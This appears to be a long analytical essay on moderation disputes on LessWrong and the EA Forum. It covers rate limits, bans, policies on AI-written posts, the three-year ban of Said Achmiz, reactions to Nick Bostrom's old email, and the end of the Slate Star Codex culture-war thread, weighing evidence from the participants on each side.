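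Several people on the list were as worried about AI as the moderators, which counts against the complainant's expectation that moderators were deliberately punishing people who doubted AI would be catastrophic. Habryka said he held himself to a higher standard before restricting anyone who disagreed with him. The flagging rule could still produce an unintended bias, because it starts from the downvotes of high-karma users. If those users are quicker to downvote a weak comment from a sceptic than an equally weak one from someone worried about AI, more sceptics will come up for review.

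Other users reacted differently to such treatment. One wrote that they had stopped taking part because of a rate limit, and that better conversations were happening elsewhere. Another, who was heavily downvoted in 2009, followed advice to read the Sequences closely and with some reverence. This user was glad of it overall, but said the effort had made them a little less kind to people very different from themselves.

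### Bans and the moderation log

Habryka prefers rate limits to bans partly because a limited user can still complain and reply to comments on their own posts. Between 2014 and 2025, moderators announced five bans in the titles of posts in LessWrong's index, the last of them Achmiz's. This count includes only bans that moderators thought needed explaining to everyone, so it leaves out spammers and most of the newcomers whom moderators remove early. A running list of warnings and bans, begun in March 2018, is now marked "defunct".

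Authors need 50 karma to ban commenters from their personal posts, which don't appear on the front page by default, and 2,000 to ban them from front-page posts. The team mentioned no change to these thresholds in its later announcements on new users, rate limits and AI writing. A regular can reach 50 karma with a few well-received comments, while 2,000 usually takes much longer. Users with 2,000 karma are also exempt from one of the automatic limits, which leaves those with the most power to ban their critics a little freer to argue with them.

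When someone asked what would count as abuse of author bans, a moderator replied that few authors used them and that none of the cases so far had needed strong pushback. If an author silenced several people with decisive criticisms, the moderator thought those critics would quite plausibly republish their comments together as a new post. That remedy suits critics who know one another and have time to write, but someone with a single good question is less likely to use it.

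LessWrong introduced a moderation log in June 2018, after a commenter had argued that users should expect, at the least, a public record of every moderation action, including author bans. A snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from around the end of 2024 shows the ten most recently rejected posts. Moderators rejected three as low-quality or beginner-level writing about AI and three for lacking a clear introduction. They rejected the other four for four different reasons, one being that the moderator couldn't tell whether the post contained anything new. The snapshot also shows eight deleted comments, three of which a spam filter had caught. The rejected comments included "Looks delicious", a reply pasted from GPT-4 and an offer of text extracted from a library of pirated books. This sample gives little support to the view that moderators mainly suppress dissent, but ten posts are too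 few to show how often they reject a good one.

For users under a rate limit, the log lists the name, the type of limit and the date it ends, but not the reason. It also does not show what happened next, such as whether a rejected newcomer tried again or a limited user returned after the three weeks.

### Civility and bans on the EA Forum

Moderators on the EA Forum also check a newcomer's first post or comment. Most that aren't spam go to the front page. A minority go to the author's "personal blog", where people can still read them but are less likely to come across them. Moderators mostly reserve bans at this stage for clear spam.

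The EA Forum's guide to norms asks people to be kind, stay on topic and be honest. It tells them to assume good faith and not to sneer or be snarky. It says moderators may delete unnecessary rudeness or ban people for it. It also forbids hate speech, deliberate misgendering and revealing the name of someone who writes anonymously. Moderators will almost certainly ban anyone they catch mass-voting against one person or using several accounts to vote on the same post.

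Users may write under pseudonyms and keep more than one account, but a ban applies to the person, so someone banned under a pseudonym may not continue under their real name. Moderators don't routinely look for other accounts, but they may check IP addresses and voting histories if they suspect evasion. Users can appeal through a form, for themselves or for somebody else. According to the guide, someone outside the moderation team will review every appeal, but this process is still in preparation.

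Of ten recent entries in the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*, four concern bans. Moderators banned one user for six months because they had strong reason to believe that four accounts voting on and reacting to his post were his own. They banned another for three months for rudeness after a warning, and a third had come back under a new name during an earlier ban. The other six entries are a warning, a locked thread, and four reminders or notes, including one about a charity's offer to match donations.

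The fourth ban went to a user called "Eugenics-Adjacent", who received six months for "flamebait and trolling". Will Aldred, the moderator who announced it, noted that the user had mostly been pushing against what they saw as groupthink in effective altruism. He wrote, "I hope I'm not making the Forum more like an echo chamber." He decided the risk was worth taking, reasoning that trolls overrun most online spaces unless somebody prevents it. The announcement doesn't reproduce the comments, so readers have to look them up to judge whether they were trolling or unwelcome criticism.

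Rate limits are harder to find. In August 2025 the EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic limits, mainly to deal with new users posting poor AI-generated text. One user worried that a committed group could silence an unpopular view with strong downvotes. He proposed applying a limit only if about two-thirds of the votes on a person's work were negative, and having moderators check by hand before limiting anyone with a good record. The head moderator said the team would consider this once it had more data.

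Moderators can impose limits here too. A case from January 2026 became public only because the user, a prolific critic of the idea that extremely powerful AI will arrive soon, told other users about it. The critic said moderators had limited them to two comments a week, with no end date, and had given no examples of bad comments when asked. The critic thought the moderators wanted less debate. Toby Tremlett, a moderator, disputed nearly all of this. He said the limit was a response to repeated sneering and to long, unproductive arguments, and that the critic had once written almost a fifth of all the words on the forum in a week.

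Other users disagreed about the case. Some found the critic confrontational but no worse than the people they argued with, and suspected that moderators were quicker to act against someone who rejected popular ideas. An infrequent poster said they often stayed out of discussions because they did not have time to deal with comments like the critic's, and thanked the moderators. Tremlett explained that he had been reluctant to announce such decisions because a private message embarrasses people less. He now thought the forum should probably bring back public notices, since without them the critic had been left to explain the limit to others. Without public notices, users also cannot count how many critics and how many supporters of popular views have been limited.

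### Posts written with AI

Both forums now have to decide how to handle text written by chatbots. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from using any. Others could use it if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The team later conceded that the style condition had amounted to a ban, which it enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. In *a letter to the editor*, a new member who had looked through rejected posts to learn the rules was surprised by how many had been rejected as suspected AI writing.

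LessWrong's 2026 policy update, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in a marked block that names the model. Light editing and help with research are exempt. Software scans the rest of the post and automatically rejects the post if that text looks too much like AI writing. This now applies to established authors as well as newcomers. The team mainly argues that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so sure of a claim, learning that a chatbot wrote the sentence doesn't answer the question.

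Neel Nanda, a well-known AI safety researcher, objected to the policy because he often dictates a draft, has a chatbot turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He read it as requiring him to mark several of his most popular posts as AI output, and he expected readers to skip anything so marked. Habryka answered that tidying up dictation was fine, and another moderator said the detector would not have flagged the posts. But Habryka would not let authors vouch for their own text, because he had seen even high-karma users misjudge how much a chatbot had changed their meaning. Nanda got his answer in the thread, but a newcomer who works the same way is more likely to get a rejection notice.

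The EA Forum chose to label AI writing and let readers decide. Tremlett and Francis (2026) introduced the first version of the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* in May. It required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. The forum's guide to norms still includes this rule, with a threshold of 10% of the text. The rule worked badly because it relied on honesty. People who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed they had edited it substantially.

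Since 3 July 2026 the EA Forum has scanned every new post with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and automatically labelled those that Pangram classifies as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Comments get no labels. The *EA Forum LLM-use policy* describes the detector as "remarkably accurate" in moderators' internal use but gives no error rate. Moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label. A label doesn't remove a post from the front page, but moderators have been moving more poor or off-topic posts off it, and they say that fully AI-written posts are nearly always one or the other.

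Some users welcomed labels on AI-written text because they come to the forum to hear from other people and find AI prose monotonous. Others thought the rules targeted the wrong thing. One commenter pointed out that someone can restate a chatbot's mistaken reasoning in their own words and get no label, while an author who has checked every claim but let the chatbot do the phrasing will get one.

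## The three-year ban of Said Achmiz

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. It is the best-documented ban in the site's history. Moderators had already warned Achmiz, limited how often he could comment and encouraged authors to block him, and both sides had argued about each step in public.

Achmiz had written more than 4,500 comments since his first in May 2010, earning about 17,000 karma. He also worked on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, and on readthesequences.com, an online edition of Yudkowsky's essays. In 2023 the moderator Ben Pace said that nobody outside Lightcone and Yudkowsky's research institute had done more to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive. Habryka said this work had made the team much slower to ban him.

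The people who have written most about the case all have a stake in it. Habryka decided on the ban, and Achmiz was the user banned. Davis, who published the most detailed critique in May 2026, is a friend of Achmiz and has asked him to criticise his drafts.

### Warnings, long threads and a rate limit

According to *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Achmiz received his first warning about eight years before the ban, when Habryka's team was relaunching the site. He had replied to a post about why Double Crux, a technique for finding what a disagreement depends on, had not become popular. He wrote that the technique's origin at the Center for Applied Rationality was "an anti-endorsement". Elizabeth van Nostrand, then a moderator, warned him and said that adding "I think that" or "for me" would have avoided much of the friction. Davis points out that the comment already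 opened with "My take".

In private messages afterwards, van Nostrand told Achmiz that the moderators would ban him unless he changed his behaviour. Achmiz replied that he got little value from the new site and that commenting was not worth taking such care over tone. The moderators ended the exchange by insisting that he be as tactful on the site as he had been in the messages, and said they would understand if he preferred to leave. He kept commenting as before, and they did not ban him.

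In 2018 Pace wrote a longer warning, in a thread that grew to about 32,000 words. He told Achmiz that there was a place for the kind of culture Achmiz wanted, but it was not LessWrong. Achmiz would be suspended for a month if he again drew an author into a long exchange, demanding a lot of explanation and giving little in return. Around New Year, about six years before the ban, Habryka wrote some 40 comments arguing that Achmiz's style was bad for the site. Habryka now says that the official warning changed nothing. But Raymond Arnold's recollection in 2023, which Habryka reprinted with the announcement, was that Achmiz had mostly avoided the pattern for a couple of years.

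The next crisis came in 2023, when Achmiz clashed with Duncan Sabien, one of the site's most successful authors. Sabien had proposed a set of norms in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. He then published *Killing Socrates*, which attacked a style of commenting that readers recognised as Achmiz's. Achmiz could not reply in the comments because Sabien had blocked him.

Arnold, who handled the dispute, found fault with both men. He thought they might be the two most complained-about users since the relaunch. He considered Sabien partly vindicated, because Sabien had reacted to a real problem that the moderators had neglected, but he thought the reaction was out of proportion. Sabien also wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day. Arnold did not think this was worth the time it would take from other work.

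Arnold explained the neglect with an imaginary scale of bad behaviour from 0 to 10, on which moderators step in at 3. Someone who keeps behaving at 2.5 never seems worth a reaction, although the harm adds up. Anyone who objects looks unreasonable to people who have seen only the latest comment.

Arnold allowed each man two more comments on the verdict and suspended both until they reached an agreement with the moderators. They could promise to change, accept a technical limit, or comment only on their own posts. Achmiz was limited to three comments per post per week for three months. He could still comment on as many posts as he liked, but could not keep up a long argument under any one of them. Arnold's post on the dispute drew 560 comments.

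In the summer of 2025 another author blocked Achmiz. Habryka says that Achmiz and others then called that author a coward on Achmiz's "shortform", a page for a user's brief posts. Wei Dai reopened the general question of author bans, and another 61,000 words followed, bringing the total with the earlier threads to about 192,000 words of argument about Achmiz. Habryka says he spent around a hundred hours on Achmiz in almost every year since the relaunch. Achmiz replies that the moderators started most of these threads and kept them going.

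Habryka announced the ban the following month. He gave Achmiz two weeks to respond in a single thread beneath the announcement and offered to attach a statement of about 3,000 words. He left the account unlocked because he trusted Achmiz not to use it.

### "Zetetic Explanation"

Habryka relied heavily on a 2018 thread under *Zetetic Explanation*, a post by Benjamin Hoffman about teaching, to illustrate his objections. Hoffman complained that conventional teaching had no connection to how students get through ordinary life and did not resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. He offered an explanation of yeast as an example of better teaching.

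Achmiz quoted the two complaints one after the other and added "Hm." Hoffman asked what Achmiz thought he had meant. Achmiz answered that the passage seemed contradictory rather than confusing, then spelled out that time-travel stories aren't real and that Robinson Crusoe is fictional too. They then argued about yeast. Hoffman thought his explanation would enable a reader to make, for instance, cider from apples. Achmiz, an experienced baker, disagreed and cited a warning in cider-making instructions that simple methods give poor results.

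Habryka and Davis interpret these comments as follows:

| Achmiz's comment | Habryka's reading | Davis's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two quotations and "Hm." | An unstated charge that Hoffman had broken a norm and deserved punishment | A terse but relevant objection that fiction is a poor guide to teaching real skills |
| The explanation of yeast would not make a reader competent | A dismissal of the author's answer as insufficient | A dismissal, but possibly a correct one, which Habryka does not consider |
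| Cider instructions that contradict Hoffman | A further hint that the author's failure to answer proves the charge | Evidence on the point in dispute |

Habryka's example is a composite, as he acknowledged in a footnote. The final steps of the pattern, in which Achmiz denies having judged anyone, come from a different thread that Habryka thought was easier to follow.

Habryka wrote that Achmiz refused "to do much cognitive labor in the rest of the thread", but this seems to be wrong. Achmiz counts more than a dozen further comments he made on the subject, totalling almost 6,000 words. Davis found that Habryka had called one of them, which was 750 words long, "a great comment" at the time and had suggested turning it into a post.

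It is harder to tell whether the comments expressed contempt. Habryka has said that he reads Achmiz's opening comments in "a sneering voice, dripping with judgment", and that the voice vanishes as soon as anyone mentions it. Some readers with less at stake also heard it. A commenter called Jimmy, who said he was fond of Achmiz and had no opinion on the ban, went through the exchange line by line. He thought it telling that Achmiz showed no surprise at finding such an obvious mistake. He suggested that somebody who respected Hoffman would have raised the same objection and then asked, "What am I missing?"

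Another reader distinguished useful small corrections from annoying ones. Pointing out that a sum in a proof starts at the wrong number is useful, even if the proof still works. But if someone says they need to fill the car with gas, it is annoying to reply that they mean the tank. The reader thought the "Hm" comment was the annoying kind. Davis replied that many people who make this complaint don't want criticism, whether or not they realise it.

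Davis also mentions that Hoffman once sent him an email that quoted two passages Davis had written and added only "?????". Davis took no offence and explained what he had meant. Replying this way need not be hostile, but that exchange was private, whereas Hoffman had to answer Achmiz in front of an audience.

Hoffman gave up on the thread in frustration and said he would delete similar ones in future. In 2025 he wrote that Achmiz was rude, dismissive and had no sense of proportion, though he did not favour a ban overall. Habryka had said that this thread and a separate quarrel with Sabien were roughly what made Hoffman leave LessWrong. But according to Davis, Hoffman kept posting there for almost two years, publishing more than 20 further posts between August 2018 and June 2020.

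### Did he drive authors away?

In a footnote to the announcement, Habryka wrote that "many top authors" cited Achmiz as a top reason for not posting or commenting on LessWrong. When Achmiz asked for examples in June 2025, Habryka had guessed that Achmiz had discouraged more than half of the authors with more than ten posts that Achmiz had commented on. He named Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, van Nostrand and himself, and added "dozens of others".

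*Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* compares this claim with authors' own statements. The table combines those statements with others that came up in Achmiz's argument with Habryka after the ban.

| Author | What the author said about Achmiz | Said he kept them from posting? |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of him, "specifically" | Yes |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | It would be good if he left | No |
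| Trinley Goldenberg | Sensed an unpleasant sneer on their own and others' posts; thanked the moderators for the ban | No |
| DirectedEvolution | One of three people who came to mind as making the site worse for them; opposed site bans for causing discomfort | No |
| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions very off-putting in 2023; a year later had liked several comments and recalled no recent bad ones | No |
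| Scott Alexander | Had "no direct opinion" and remembered no personal experience of him | No |
| Jacob Falkovich | Had a bad impression at first, which became positive in 2018 | No |

Davis contacted Alexander in July 2025. Alexander had heard that Achmiz was very confrontational and agreed that such people can make a site less pleasant, but he could say no more. Habryka then said that he and Alexander had discussed LessWrong's comments in about 2019 and that Achmiz's name had come up. When Davis asked again in May 2026, Alexander answered that he didn't remember and "basically" trusted Habryka. Alexander's answers leave open whether the conversation took place, but they do not support the claim that Achmiz had put him off the site.

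In an older statement, from 2018, Falkovich wrote that Achmiz had struck him as disagreeable, but that his impression became positive when he learned Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka called the case "complicated" and thought Falkovich might have complained to him before writing the statement. Davis also emailed Yudkowsky, who did not reply.

The five people Habryka named were himself, a former moderator who wanted Achmiz gone, two people who did not confirm the claim, and one who could not be reached. Davis concludes that Sabien is the only clear public example, and that two errors in such a short list are a reason to distrust the claim about "dozens" of others Habryka did not name.

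Other evidence comes from private complaints, which outsiders cannot check. In 2023 Arnold recalled complaints about Achmiz from seven non-moderators with more than 2,000 karma. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left LessWrong some years earlier. Three or four others said he was a central example of behaviour that made them take part less or kept them from having important kinds of conversation there. Arnold thought at least five less prominent users had also complained. Achmiz replied that the tally could mislead even if Arnold had invented nothing, because Arnold might have remembered or summarised the complaints inaccurately, as Achmiz believed Habryka had.

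Arnold's tally is more modest than Habryka's claim and easier to believe. It suggests that Achmiz put off perhaps four or five established users, plus an unknown number of people who never complained. Public statements probably understate the effect, since people who have given up on a forum have little reason to return and explain why. But authors who stayed partly because of Achmiz had no reason to write to the moderators either.

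The argument over this evidence also exemplified what each side disliked in the other. Achmiz wrote that, to his knowledge, no claim of this kind had ever turned out to be straightforwardly true. Habryka spent 20 minutes searching old threads and found Sabien's comment to Achmiz about the essay. He was exasperated at having to look for something Achmiz had already read. Achmiz said that he did not remember every comment involving him, and that an administrator should have to prove such claims even to someone who knows they are true.

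They also disagreed about who counts as a top author. Habryka said he meant roughly the 50 or 100 active authors who he thought contributed most to the site. Achmiz objected that this made a claim about "top authors" depend on whom Habryka liked. Another user thought the phrase fell somewhere between a measurable fact and one man's taste, and that most readers would understand it that way.

Habryka's main answer was that none of this affected the outcome. He said that "no author complaints were load-bearing" and that he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis finds this strange, because one would expect authors to complain about a commenter bad enough to threaten the site, so a lack of complaints should count against the claim that he was a threat. Pace, defending the decision, called the complaints a sign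 of the problem and not the problem itself. On that view they are still evidence, so their number and content still matter.

Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone who keeps asking easily answered questions in a seminar. Achmiz suggested another test, inviting readers to find all his comments that amounted to "Examples?" and count how often anyone had readily supplied some. If authors usually could, the questions at least took little effort to answer. Otherwise, he had found gaps in their posts, although the count would not show whether those gaps were important.

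### Whether blocking him was enough

Eight users had already banned Achmiz from commenting on their posts, more than had banned any other user. Davis, who regards author bans as the milder remedy, asks why these bans didn't solve the problem.

Habryka first answers that people could not ignore Achmiz's questions, because readers would take silence as an admission. He quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who leaves a simple request for clarification unanswered "should be interpreted as ignorant". The moderators and several authors had rejected this idea, but most people who came across one of Achmiz's questions had never seen that discussion.

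Davis says the quotation is misleading without a comment Achmiz posted later the same day, which explained that the author need not reply personally because someone else could answer or link to an answer. In 2023 Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought unproductive, including his own. These statements soften his position, but he still thought that requests for definitions and examples were productive, and that authors who habitually ignored good questions deserved to lose readers' respect. An author deciding whether to answer such a question could reasonably feel some pressure.

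Habryka's second answer concerns what happened when authors did block Achmiz. By Habryka's account, the moderators first asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him replies, and later encouraged authors to ban him themselves. Achmiz responded that authors who did so were acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment. Achmiz behaved better for some months after the 2023 rate limit, but in 2025 he did the same thing again.

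Achmiz disputes this history. He says that the comment Habryka links to as the original request announced a plan to downvote him but did not ask him for anything. He also denies ever calling for anyone to censure an author. Davis reviewed the shortform comments from 2025. In one, Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of. In another, he published a comment he had finished before discovering that he was blocked. He also answered people who were discussing him in places where he could not respond. He stopped examining another user's ban history when a moderator told him to.

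A commenter on Davis's critique said it was disingenuous to recommend author bans as a remedy while Achmiz and his allies publicly called people cowards for using them. Davis conceded that Achmiz arguably attacked the feature, but said he himself supported it. He compared it to blocking on Twitter, which stops a person from replying to you but not from criticising you elsewhere.

If authors expected public scorn for blocking Achmiz, the number who did so would understate how many wanted to. Others might not have known that they could block him. One user, who defended the site ban because he wanted to protect conscientious friends from distracting objections, learned from the discussion that author bans existed. Newer authors also lacked the karma to use them. These are reasons to doubt that eight author bans had solved the problem, but they also suggest that the moderators could have tried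 milder remedies than a site ban, such as publicising the feature, lowering the karma requirement, or forbidding users to insult authors who used it.

People on both sides proposed other solutions. Achmiz suggested an "ignore" function, which he offered to help design, and separate sections of the site with different standards of rigour. Anna Salamon, whose 2016 essay had inspired the relaunch, suggested blocking Achmiz from commenting on everyone's posts by default and letting individual authors readmit him. Habryka had considered a permanent notice on Achmiz's profile to warn people about his questions, but thought it would be cruel and prolong the hostility.

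Salamon supported the moderators' authority and accepted that the burden on them had become unsustainable, but said she would have decided differently. Achmiz's comments had made her feel a little safer in several threads that she watched but did not dare to join. She also thought Hoffman's irritation counted against Davis's view, because Hoffman was not trying to control his reputation unfairly but still had not found it easy to downvote Achmiz and move on.

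### The judge and the appeal

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka gives three reasons for deciding against recruiting a panel of impartial judges for cases like this. Good judges would be hard to find and expensive, because the work takes a lot of time and some knowledge of moderation. Panel members would probably not try very hard, since neither their pay nor their reputation would depend on how LessWrong fared. He also thinks committees make decisions that are easy to defend instead of good ones. He would rather have unhappy users talk to one responsible person who might change his mind during the conversation.

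He set himself some rules in place of a panel. He would wait at least a few days, away from any heated thread, before banning an established contributor. He would encourage colleagues who disagreed to publish their views, make past decisions easier to find, and almost always let the banned person publish a defence on the site.

These rules may make decisions more careful without making the judge impartial. Habryka had argued with Achmiz for years and considered himself one of the authors Achmiz had discouraged. An outsider would have needed about 13 hours to read the four long threads at 250 words a minute, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer but much less than the 60-plus hours Habryka spent on the announcement alone.

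A user who disagrees with a decision can message the moderators or write a post about it. Habryka says they can also try to get him dismissed, by persuading either Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator or Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. He admits that it is less clear than he would like who has the power to dismiss him. Vaniver, a long-standing user who sits on the board, has defended the ban and describes it as something "we" did, so an appeal to the board would reach at least one person who had already taken a side.

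The right to protest in a post was also narrower than it first appeared. Around the start of September 2025, the user Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. The post received 48 karma from 19 votes. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and moved the discussion to a comment under his announcement, because he did not want separate posts reopening the case. He said moderators routinely merge and move threads. Davis searched the site's database in May 2026 and looked at 80 unlisted posts, but found no other case in which moderators had hidden an established user's personal post over the author's objection.

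Habryka worried that many readers treat silence as an admission of error, so each new post would oblige him to spend more time replying. He said Achmiz's questions had a similar effect on authors. Davis objects that readers could have discussed the ban without Habryka, and that a moderator's convenience is a poor reason to make criticism of him less visible. Davis published an 18,000-word critique on LessWrong, where it had a positive score despite much disagreement in the comments.

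### Vaniver's defence

Achmiz complained that Habryka had presented a disagreement as a failure to learn. In the announcement, Habryka had written of trying to get him to "understand and learn" how to be a good commenter. Achmiz said he could equally well say he had spent seven years trying to teach Habryka to run a forum. He thought it would have been honest to write that the two had argued for years and that Habryka remained convinced he was right. Habryka answered that he had written "by my lights" to mark it as his own judgement, and that he would not object if Achmiz described him the same way.

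Vaniver accepts that this is a disagreement about principles. As he describes it, the older LessWrong culture put correctness above nearly everything else, while the newer one also considers what it takes to keep people participating. He thinks Achmiz and Davis give some of those considerations no weight. After years of asking Achmiz to be easier to deal with, the moderators told him that he would have to continue elsewhere if he wouldn't change.

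Vaniver's main example is the Royal Society, the English scientific body founded in the seventeenth century. He says its members took social graces seriously because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying observations. In his account, courtesy helped the group find more truth but did not take priority over it. He admits relying mostly on one historian.

Davis had thought that the Society succeeded because of experiments and its refusal to take anyone's word for a result. Another commenter, who had read some of the original sources, suggested that Davis and Vaniver were both partly right. Gentlemen of the time might fight a duel over an accusation of lying. The Society's etiquette let them report that an experiment had failed when they repeated it, without implying that the first man had lied. If this is accurate, the Society used manners to make checking easier. That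 supports Vaniver's claim that courtesy can serve truth, but it is a weaker argument for removing someone who checks other people's claims.

In 2013 Vaniver criticised Yudkowsky for wanting to delete comments that discouraged contributors, and argued that people could learn to take criticism well. He now thinks he was generalising from his own experience and should have asked other people about theirs. Davis replies that this does not show why Vaniver's earlier view was wrong, since resilience is a skill that people can learn and a site about reasoning ought to encourage it. Vaniver answers that requiring resilience of everyone does not produce it. He thinks Achmiz did not, on balance, make people more eager to see the truth win.

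### What changed afterwards

Nine months after the ban, Davis's critique and the long discussion beneath it still contained no count of posts, comments or returning authors before and after. Habryka's announcement gave no baseline figures either. Comparing totals would reveal little about the ban's effect, because chatbots were sending new readers to the site over the same period. A more informative test would be whether the authors whose posts Achmiz had commented on most wrote more after August 2025, compared with similar authors he had rarely answered. Researchers could also compare how often commenters asked for examples and how often authors corrected their posts before and after the ban.

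The few individual reports conflict. One user wrote that they commented more now that Achmiz could not make them regret it. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, said that LessWrong had become less useful to her over the past year because she valued specific philosophical criticism, at which Achmiz was "far above average". She was not sure how much of the decline the ban had caused. Davis used to write many posts exclusively for LessWrong, but now intends to do so only when a post is about the community itself.

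One person had spent about a year and a half among people with very strange beliefs about language models, and wanted to write a long post so somebody could tell them if they were being foolish. Each time they considered it, they expected downvotes and no questions, and thought, "but Said got banned". Habryka replied that Achmiz had hardly ever commented on anything related to AI, so he probably would not have answered the post anyway.

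## Disputes over offensive views and accusations of misconduct

Habryka banned Achmiz for the way he argued. In other disputes, people objected to what someone believed or had allegedly done to another person. Moderators had less control over these disputes because journalists, charities, a university and strangers on social media also took part.

### Nick Bostrom's email

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make the dangers of superintelligent AI an academic subject. In early 2023, while directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he published *Apology for an Old Email*, which disclosed a message he had sent 26 years earlier, as a student, to an unmoderated mailing list about future technology. He had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, and The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reported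 that he wanted to disclose the message first.

Bostrom's message came from a discussion of offensive ways of talking. It crudely stated that Black people are less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (Gault and Pearson, 2023) quoted his comment on the claim: "I like that sentence and think it is true."

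Bostrom admitted writing all this. He called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and noted that he had apologised to the list within 24 hours. He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups was not his field and that he would leave it to people with more knowledge. Many readers thought he should have rejected the idea outright, while others were glad he hadn't claimed to be more certain than he was.

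The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a single paragraph. Oxford investigated and wrote to him in August 2023. In the passages he has published, the university said it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. That finding does not settle how much damage his email did.

The institute closed in April 2024 because of a long quarrel with Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to its final report. The faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The email did not start the quarrel, since it surfaced more than two years after the freeze, but it may have made the institute harder to defend.

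On the EA Forum, moderators opened one thread for discussing the Bostrom apology and took other posts about it off the default front page, which they had not tried before. Seven of the discussions listed in *Bostrom apology*, the forum's index to the affair, drew a total of 515 comments.

### Honesty and the cost of debate

In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, Habiba Banu (2023) argued that Bostrom had focused on the email's age and on people who might smear him, without showing that he understood the harm. She objected to the email's claim as well as its slur. She wrote that American eugenics programmes sterilised about 60,000 people and that defendants at Nuremberg cited an American eugenicist's book. People who know this history may reasonably distrust anyone who repeats the claim, even in polite language. Banu said she would be uncomfortable in a community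 where such views were common.

She also wrote that she almost never posted on the forum, found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard, and did not plan to argue at length in the comments. An open debate can keep people out without any rule against them. Taking part is more draining for people whose own intelligence is in question than for people who see the subject as a puzzle, and some of them will stay out. The comments then come mostly from people who found the debate bearable, so they are a poor guide to how many readers felt demeaned.

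*Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* made a related argument about trust. The writer imagined surveys finding that effective altruists were uglier and more stupid than other people. The writer would report such a result carefully, if it mattered, and would not want someone who announced it bluntly and with relish to look after their interests or lead an institute for humanity's future. But the writer was glad that Bostrom had not misstated his beliefs under pressure.

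Under Banu's post, a Black user from Nigeria, who was living in Britain and training for work on AI safety, said the episode had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom. They were relieved that he hadn't pretended to hold a more acceptable view, and thought the movement would do less good if its leading thinkers felt obliged to pretend. Another user asked whether one man's sense of integrity was worth hurting other Black members and making the movement's work harder. A third thought rationalists had taught effective altruists to admire indifference to public opinion. This user gave the example of an atheist in rural Afghanistan who wants better treatment for women, and said nobody would listen to that argument if the atheist also announced that God does not exist.

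These people disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom can be honest without volunteering his opinion or phrasing it as an insult, as long as he doesn't profess a belief he doesn't hold. A forum could therefore require careful phrasing without asking anyone to lie. But Banu also objects to polite statements, which a rule about phrasing can't address. A forum still has to decide whether to allow a courteous post arguing for inherited racial differences. EA Forum moderators did not have to decide this when they banned "Eugenics-Adjacent", because they cited trolling.

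Some users feared that strict speech norms would also exclude people. *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* argued this about neurodiverse people, who may find unwritten taboos hard to follow. A user who likes to consider claims apart from their social associations replied that the biggest taboos, such as race and intelligence, are usually obvious. Bostrom's email showed that he knew which taboos he was breaking. This answers the argument in Bostrom's case, but not for someone who breaks a less familiar rule by accident.

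People on opposite sides said that the affair had pushed them away. A commenter on *Do better, please* wrote that the forum's response had shaken their faith in effective altruism more than the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The commenter could no longer recommend the movement, because a friend who looked at the forum might wonder whether the commenter was racist. The early thread *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* expressed concern that members would hesitate to stay or become more visibly involved. Habryka, who objected to the condemnation, wrote under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* that little from the organisation had ever made him feel so badly represented or so alienated. None of these statements of feeling and intention shows that anyone left.

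### The culture-war thread

Four years earlier, readers of Slate Star Codex had lost a discussion thread over similar complaints. A reader had set up a subreddit for the blog, and arguments about race, gender and Donald Trump soon began taking it over. The moderators confined these subjects to one weekly thread so that people could avoid them. The thread then grew to thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog.

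In *RIP Culture War Thread*, Alexander (2019) explained why the thread closed. Critics had described it as a haven for neo-Nazis and extended the charge to him. People posted his real name, messaged his friends, offered money for information that would discredit him and, in one case, phoned the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. He left out links and specifics to avoid encouraging them, and acknowledged that this makes his account harder to check. He also conceded that some of the hostility came from his own opinions and bad judgement.

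Alexander had a breakdown and asked the moderators to move the thread elsewhere. The moderators and a few others voted 5–4 to move it. One of the moderators taught at a college and thought his job was at risk while the subreddit hosted such discussions.

Alexander defends the thread partly by citing a survey of his readers. Among those who took part in the thread, 51% placed themselves left of centre and 49% right. About 13% opposed homosexuality, 9% opposed using transgender people's preferred pronouns and 7% identified with the alt-right. One person identified as a neo-Nazi. These figures refute the claim that the thread consisted entirely of extremists, but they don't show how many comments each group wrote. If the most extreme tenth of participants wrote half the comments, the thread would look much more extreme to a visitor than the survey suggests.

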